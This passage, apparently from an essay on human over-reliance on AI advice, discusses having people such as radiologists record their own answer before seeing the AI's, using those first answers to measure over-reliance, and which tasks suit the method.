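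If the AI is usually right, getting people to agree with it less across the board does more harm than good, as with the warning colour in the first section. Answering first therefore has to make people more selective about when they agree. It seems to have done so in the meal experiment, but with only 19 radiologists, it is hard to say how often it fails to do this.

Recorded first answers also help measure over-reliance, as in the first section. A hospital could ask for them in a small share of cases without slowing down the rest.

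The method suits tasks in which people have something to contribute, such as reading an X-ray or reviewing a contract. It makes little sense for looking up facts. A shopper who asks an assistant for the cargo space of a Toyota 4Runner could only guess at the figure first, and guessing would not help them notice that the assistant had given the figure with the seats up.
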